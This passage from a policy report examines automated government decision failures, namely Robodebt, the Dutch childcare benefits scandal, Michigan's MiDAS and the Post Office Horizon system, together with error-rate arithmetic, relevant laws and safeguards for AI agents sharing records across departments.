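Central control can still be more secure on average. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes the security company Tenable as saying that small utilities typically have no security staff for control equipment. A shared centre could afford to hire such staff. Suppose each of 30 separate plants has a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, while a well-defended centre controlling all 30 has a 0.5 per cent chance. Central control would then reduce the average number of plants affected from 0.6 a year to 0.15.

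But the failures then happen at the same time, as they do when many benefit offices share one program. In one year out of 200, all 30 plants would need extra staff at once to run them by hand. The centre is also a more valuable target than any single plant, so attackers may try harder and the yearly chance of failure may rise above 0.5 per cent.

A city can keep most of the benefit of central control while limiting the central system's power. The system may request a pump speed or a dose, while a local device at each plant enforces fixed limits that nobody can change remotely. Each plant should also be able to run without the central system, so that the utility can disconnect it during an attack. In July 2026 CISA and its partners advised infrastructure operators to prepare to isolate vital control systems during an attack and keep essential services going by manual or alternative means.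 The utility should therefore disconnect each plant at least once a year and have staff run it locally for a day.

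## Benefits, debts and permits decided by government systems

When a government office wrongly demands money from hundreds of thousands of people, the error is less obvious than a power failure because each person receives a separate letter and may assume the mistake is their own. To contest the demand, they have to notice the error, work out how the office made it and find evidence against it, often while the office is already taking the money. People who depend on benefits usually have the least time and money for this.

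A faulty rule in the software is often the single point of failure in such an office, because the software applies it to everyone and a backup computer would do the same. The office also has no equivalent of the chlorine cut-off, since no instrument can measure whether a debt exists. The closest substitute is a person who checks the original evidence.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's benefit agency, the Department of Human Services, had compared claimants' declared income with tax records for years. A discrepancy prompted an official to check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact pay details. Officials did this for about 20,000 files a year. A Royal Commission investigated what replaced it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. From 2015 the process worked like this:

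1. The department compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared each fortnight.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
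4. If the average for a fortnight was more than the person could earn on full benefit, the software treated the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt. The department often added a 10 per cent penalty.

Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so averaging works only for people with steady pay. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully declares no income while on benefit. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her pay looks like A$1,000 in each, including those when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates this debt:

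13 × (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$5,850

With the penalty, the department demands A$6,435 from someone who owes nothing.

The same rule can miss a real debt. If she had claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was working and declared only half of the A$2,000 she earned in each, the average would have matched her declarations.

A discrepancy justified asking a question, but the department treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it. People needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that it would use averaging on most of the others. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to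 raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

### Why the warnings didn't stop it

In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It had previously reviewed about that many files a year. Lawyers had questioned averaging almost two years before the letters began.

| Date | Warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which ran benefit policy, said averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed |
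| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal | Senior officials gave an untrue explanation of the 2014 advice, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme's rules matched the law |
| From 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | The Department of Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else |
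| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said that averaging could not prove the debt in a Federal Court case | The Department of Human Services recalculated that debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General |

Almost all of these protections relied on the same two departments to pass on information or act on it, so they were less independent than they look. This was a common-cause failure caused by people. The tribunal also didn't publish its first-level decisions, so people couldn't cite earlier successful appeals.

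In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, and the Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid.

### The settlements and the corruption findings

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to refund the money and cancel the debts, and paid another A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved the settlement thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew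 the scheme was unlawful.

That view rested on incomplete evidence. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The judge, Beach (2026), approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and noting many documented deaths connected to its debts.

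Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* confirms the sums and says that fixed payments, the quicker of two options, should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Most are A$1,000 or A$1,750. But even to be compensated, victims had to notice a letter and respond by registering. Only about 125,000 did, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the people who received an unlawful debt.

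The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in court and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

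It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal no longer needed legislation, a finding he rejects. An official can therefore fail badly in checking a system without being corrupt, which is a good reason to require the legal advice itself in the approval file, as the Royal Commission recommended for future Cabinet proposals.

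### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance and account for it to the tax office afterwards. Between 2004 and 2019, the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and demanded that they repay the full allowance, sometimes over minor mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

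The harm came mainly from this all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,000 and the parent can prove payments of only €9,900. The parent would repay €90 if the office reduced the allowance in proportion, but under the office's rule the parent had to repay all €9,000.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as a factor and that officials received no explanation for a high score. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million that year for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

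Having officials make the decisions and allowing parents to go to court did not protect the parents. Judges upheld the harsh interpretation of the law for years, although a parliamentary inquiry found that the law did not necessarily require it (NL Times, 2020). The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

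The Dutch government offered each victim of the childcare benefits scandal at least €30,000. About 9,000 families qualified at first, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit scandal victims to get €30,000 compensation* (2020), but many more came forward. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, as summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million. A flat payment spares victims from having to prove their losses, but it also attracts claims from people who lost nothing. Good records of each decision would help an office avoid both burdening victims with proof and paying people who lost nothing.

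### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013 to find fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period that included weeks when they had not worked. It then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case.

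The penalty was four times the overpayment, which also had to be repaid. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 therefore owed $5,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent | About 34,200 |
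| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44 per cent | About 9,900 |

The lower figure shows that an official's involvement is weak evidence that a decision is right. Automation bias may partly explain why staff missed errors, as may a lack of time or independent evidence. The figure doesn't prove that staff caught half the errors, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

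### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, subpostmasters, who ran local post offices under contract, had to make up any cash missing from their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system, to calculate how much cash should be there. The Post Office, employers and courts often treated Horizon's figures as conclusive, although it didn't decide that anyone was guilty and so was not strictly an automated decision system.

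Some of Horizon's figures were wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen froze, and each further press of the button recorded the transfer again. Horizon showed £32,000, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found many similar cases, although the Post Office had corrected most of them.

The law made such errors hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a computer's records only if they showed that it was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 because it seemed impractical for routine records, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Subpostmasters had to supply that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

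Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases involving data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

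Some presumption that computers work correctly is reasonable, since few trials could proceed if someone had to prove that every phone and cash machine worked. It becomes unfair when the computer's owner is also the accuser and the computer's figure is the main evidence that anything is missing. The owner should then have to disclose the error logs, known faults and record of changes before relying on the figure.

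### Software, policy and management

The word "algorithm" suggests that better programming would have prevented these failures. Sorting the causes shows how far that is true.

| | Software | Policy | Management | Would correct code have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Averaged income as designed, with separate bugs such as counting some earnings twice | Made people disprove a debt | Concealed legal doubts and ignored the tribunal's reasoning | No |
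| **Dutch allowances** | Ranked applications using nationality | Demanded full repayment for small faults | Treated parents as fraudsters and resisted correction | No |
| **MiDAS** | Misjudged when people earned money and issued fraud findings alone | Treated silence as evidence of fraud | Left the system running for almost two years | Only in part |
| **Horizon** | Created false shortfalls | Made subpostmasters liable for losses | Prosecuted people and failed to disclose faults | Mostly |

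Of these cases, only Horizon began with software bugs. A technical audit that checked whether the software met its specification might have passed Robodebt's income averaging, because the unlawful rule was in the specification. An auditor therefore has to check the rule against the law, then follow several real complaints to see whether they led to changes for other people.

### When most of the accusations are wrong

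A benefits office can accuse mostly innocent people even if its rule is lawful and its software sounds accurate. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 2 per cent of them were overpaid. If the software flags 90 per cent of the overpaid claimants and 5 per cent of everyone else, it flags 18,000 people who were overpaid and 49,000 who were not.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
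| Claimants | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Notices sent | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |

Of the 67,000 notices, 49,000 (73 per cent) are wrong. Correctly paid people outnumber overpaid people by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more notices than a high detection rate among the overpaid. To keep wrong notices to 5 per cent of the total, the software could flag no more than about one in 1,000 correctly paid people.

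A careful check by an official can remove most of the wrong notices. If officials reject 90 per cent of the wrong notices and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the right ones, 4,900 wrong notices and 17,100 right ones remain. Checking every notice takes about 14 full-time staff at 20 minutes a case. But 22 per cent of the remaining notices are wrong, so an official's approval is not enough to justify taking the money at once.

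The office may not notice the problem if it relies on appeals to measure its errors. If one in ten of the 49,000 people who received incorrect notices appeals and wins, the office overturns 4,900 notices out of 67,000. Its managers could then report that 93 per cent of notices stood, even though only 27 per cent were correct. A random check of unchallenged notices would give a better estimate of the error rate.

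The same arithmetic applies to Horizon. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 balances. That makes 144 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 144 a year, any given shortfall is as likely to come from the software as from a thief, even though the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

### What an office needs before it automates decisions

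First, a named lawyer should confirm in writing that the law permits both the rule and the use of software to apply it. The people approving the system should read that advice in full. If the rule changes, the lawyer has to review it again.

The person affected needs reasons specific enough to check. A proper notice to the woman in the averaging example would read: "We assumed you earned A$1,000 between 2 and 15 March, because we divided your yearly pay by 26." She and the official who had to sign the letter could see the mistake immediately. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also recommends making business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

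The office must notify the person before the decision takes effect. It should confirm that they received the notice, because someone who doesn't reply may simply have moved. If the office can't reach them, an official should look for other evidence, such as pay records from the employer. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommends that debt recovery stop while anyone is reviewing or disputing the debt, unless the law expressly permits it to continue.

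Someone must also have the power to reverse the decision for everyone affected by the same error. When a tribunal finds fault with a rule, the office should suspend similar cases until it has appealed the ruling or changed the rule. Publishing the ruling lets others check whether the office has done so.

The office also has to be able to hear the appeals its errors could produce. It should assume that everyone who receives a wrong notice will appeal, since a system that works only because people give up is not fair. This gives a limit:

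notices per year = appeals the office can hear per year ÷ share of notices that are wrong

If an office can hear 10,000 appeals a year and 73 per cent of its notices are wrong, it should send no more than about 13,700 notices a year, since about 10,000 of those will be wrong. With the official check, the limit rises to about 45,000, well above the 22,000 notices that remain. Some people will also appeal against correct notices, so the office needs spare capacity. Robodebt went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week without any such calculation.

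### Automate approvals, not refusals

A benefit office that lets software approve claims but leaves refusals to officials avoids many of these problems. Canada's immigration department follows a similar rule for visitor visas. In 2018 it began using software to sort applications from China and India, and later extended the system to other countries. The software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but an officer still checks for security or criminal concerns. All other applications go to officers, and the software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The department reported that it assessed routine applications 87 per cent faster.

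A rule that lets software approve applications but not refuse them doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the software quickly approves 60 per cent of applicants from one country and 20 per cent from another, and everyone else waits eight weeks for an officer's decision. Applicants from the second country are then twice as likely to wait. Officers may also start to treat the cases they receive as suspicious, knowing that the software has already approved the easy ones.

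The department could test for this by sending officers a random sample of applications that the software would have approved, unmarked among the rest. If officers refuse many of these, either the software is approving people it shouldn't or officers are assuming the worst about every file they receive. Experienced staff can examine the disputed cases to find out which.

Approvals can also do harm. A building permit affects the neighbours, a licence for an unsafe care home affects its residents, and a benefit payment that is too high may become a debt two years later. When software lets a payment lapse because someone hasn't renewed a form, it is in effect refusing them. A better version of the rule would let software decide alone when the decision favours the applicant, harms nobody else and doesn't leave the applicant with a bill if it proves wrong. Every other decision needs a person with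 time to examine it.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments mostly rely on the last exception.

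Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's highest court has narrowed the gap this leaves. In 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system actually used their data. An agency that has an official approve every score may therefore still fall under Article 22. The article would have helped the Dutch parents little, however, because officials did examine their files and people wrote the harshest rule.

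Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about them and let them comment, challenge the result and obtain human intervention. A stricter test remains for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as many disability benefit decisions would. The Act also makes clear that human involvement must be meaningful, so an automatic signature doesn't count. The Act's weakness is that these safeguards can begin after the decision has taken effect, when the person affected may already have lost money.

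Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions in late 2026, more than three years after the Royal Commission recommended considering one. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to implement the commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) explains that the bill would create a single framework for federal agencies, require them to tell people when they had used automation, and let officials override the result. Bills from independent members seldom pass without government support.

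In July the government promised a framework, led by the Attorney-General, to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). It also proposed a law that would allow automation in the national disability insurance scheme. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the law would cover decisions that normally need human judgement and make them harder to review (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

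*OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) describes a narrower duty that starts in Australia on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the country's privacy law will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes and what personal information it uses. This should help journalists and researchers find such systems. It will do less for someone who receives a wrong debt notice, because a privacy policy doesn't explain individual decisions.

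Carney, a former member of the appeals tribunal whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, doubts that new rules of this kind go far enough. He argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. Robodebt supports this argument, because the law already required the department to use actual fortnightly income, and the department might also have resisted a second law requiring an explanation. Rights work best when somebody outside the department can enforce them for a whole group, as the class action eventually did.

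### When agents act across departments

Robodebt combined records from two agencies. AI agents could combine records from many more and act on what they find, and governments such as the UAE's are building shared platforms for these agents.

Suppose a tax agent wrongly concludes from an old electricity bill that a separated couple still live together. A benefits agent then reduces the woman's payment, a housing agent raises her rent, and a childcare agent starts recovering last year's subsidy. Each may apply its department's rules correctly. She receives three letters, none of which mentions the electricity bill, and an appeal to the housing office won't correct the tax record.

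Independent errors accumulate. If a case passes through five agents and each makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, about 5 per cent of people will face at least one mistake. One false fact copied by all five is worse, because the departments then appear to confirm each other. An official who sees the same address in five files may not realise that all five copies came from one guess.

Agents could also prevent this kind of harm. Robodebt used averages partly because its data showed only total pay for a period. An agent could request the pay records for each fortnight, find that the woman in the averaging example had no work while on benefit, and close the case without writing to her. If there appeared to be a debt, the agent could gather the evidence for an official. This would be faster than the old manual review and would not shift the burden of proof.

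Departments that share information about a person need additional rules. Every fact should carry a record of its source and whether anyone has confirmed it. No department should reduce a payment because of a fact that the recipient is disputing elsewhere. One office should be responsible for the whole case, and when it corrects a fact, every agent that used the fact should reopen its decision. Each department also needs its own legal authority to receive the information and act on it.

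Before launch, the departments can use a fictitious claimant to test whether correcting an error also reverses the decisions based on it. They enter a false address in one system, wait for the other agents to act on it, then correct the address and measure how many decisions are reversed automatically and how long that takes. If staff have to find and undo even one decision by hand, the agents aren't ready to make decisions against real people.
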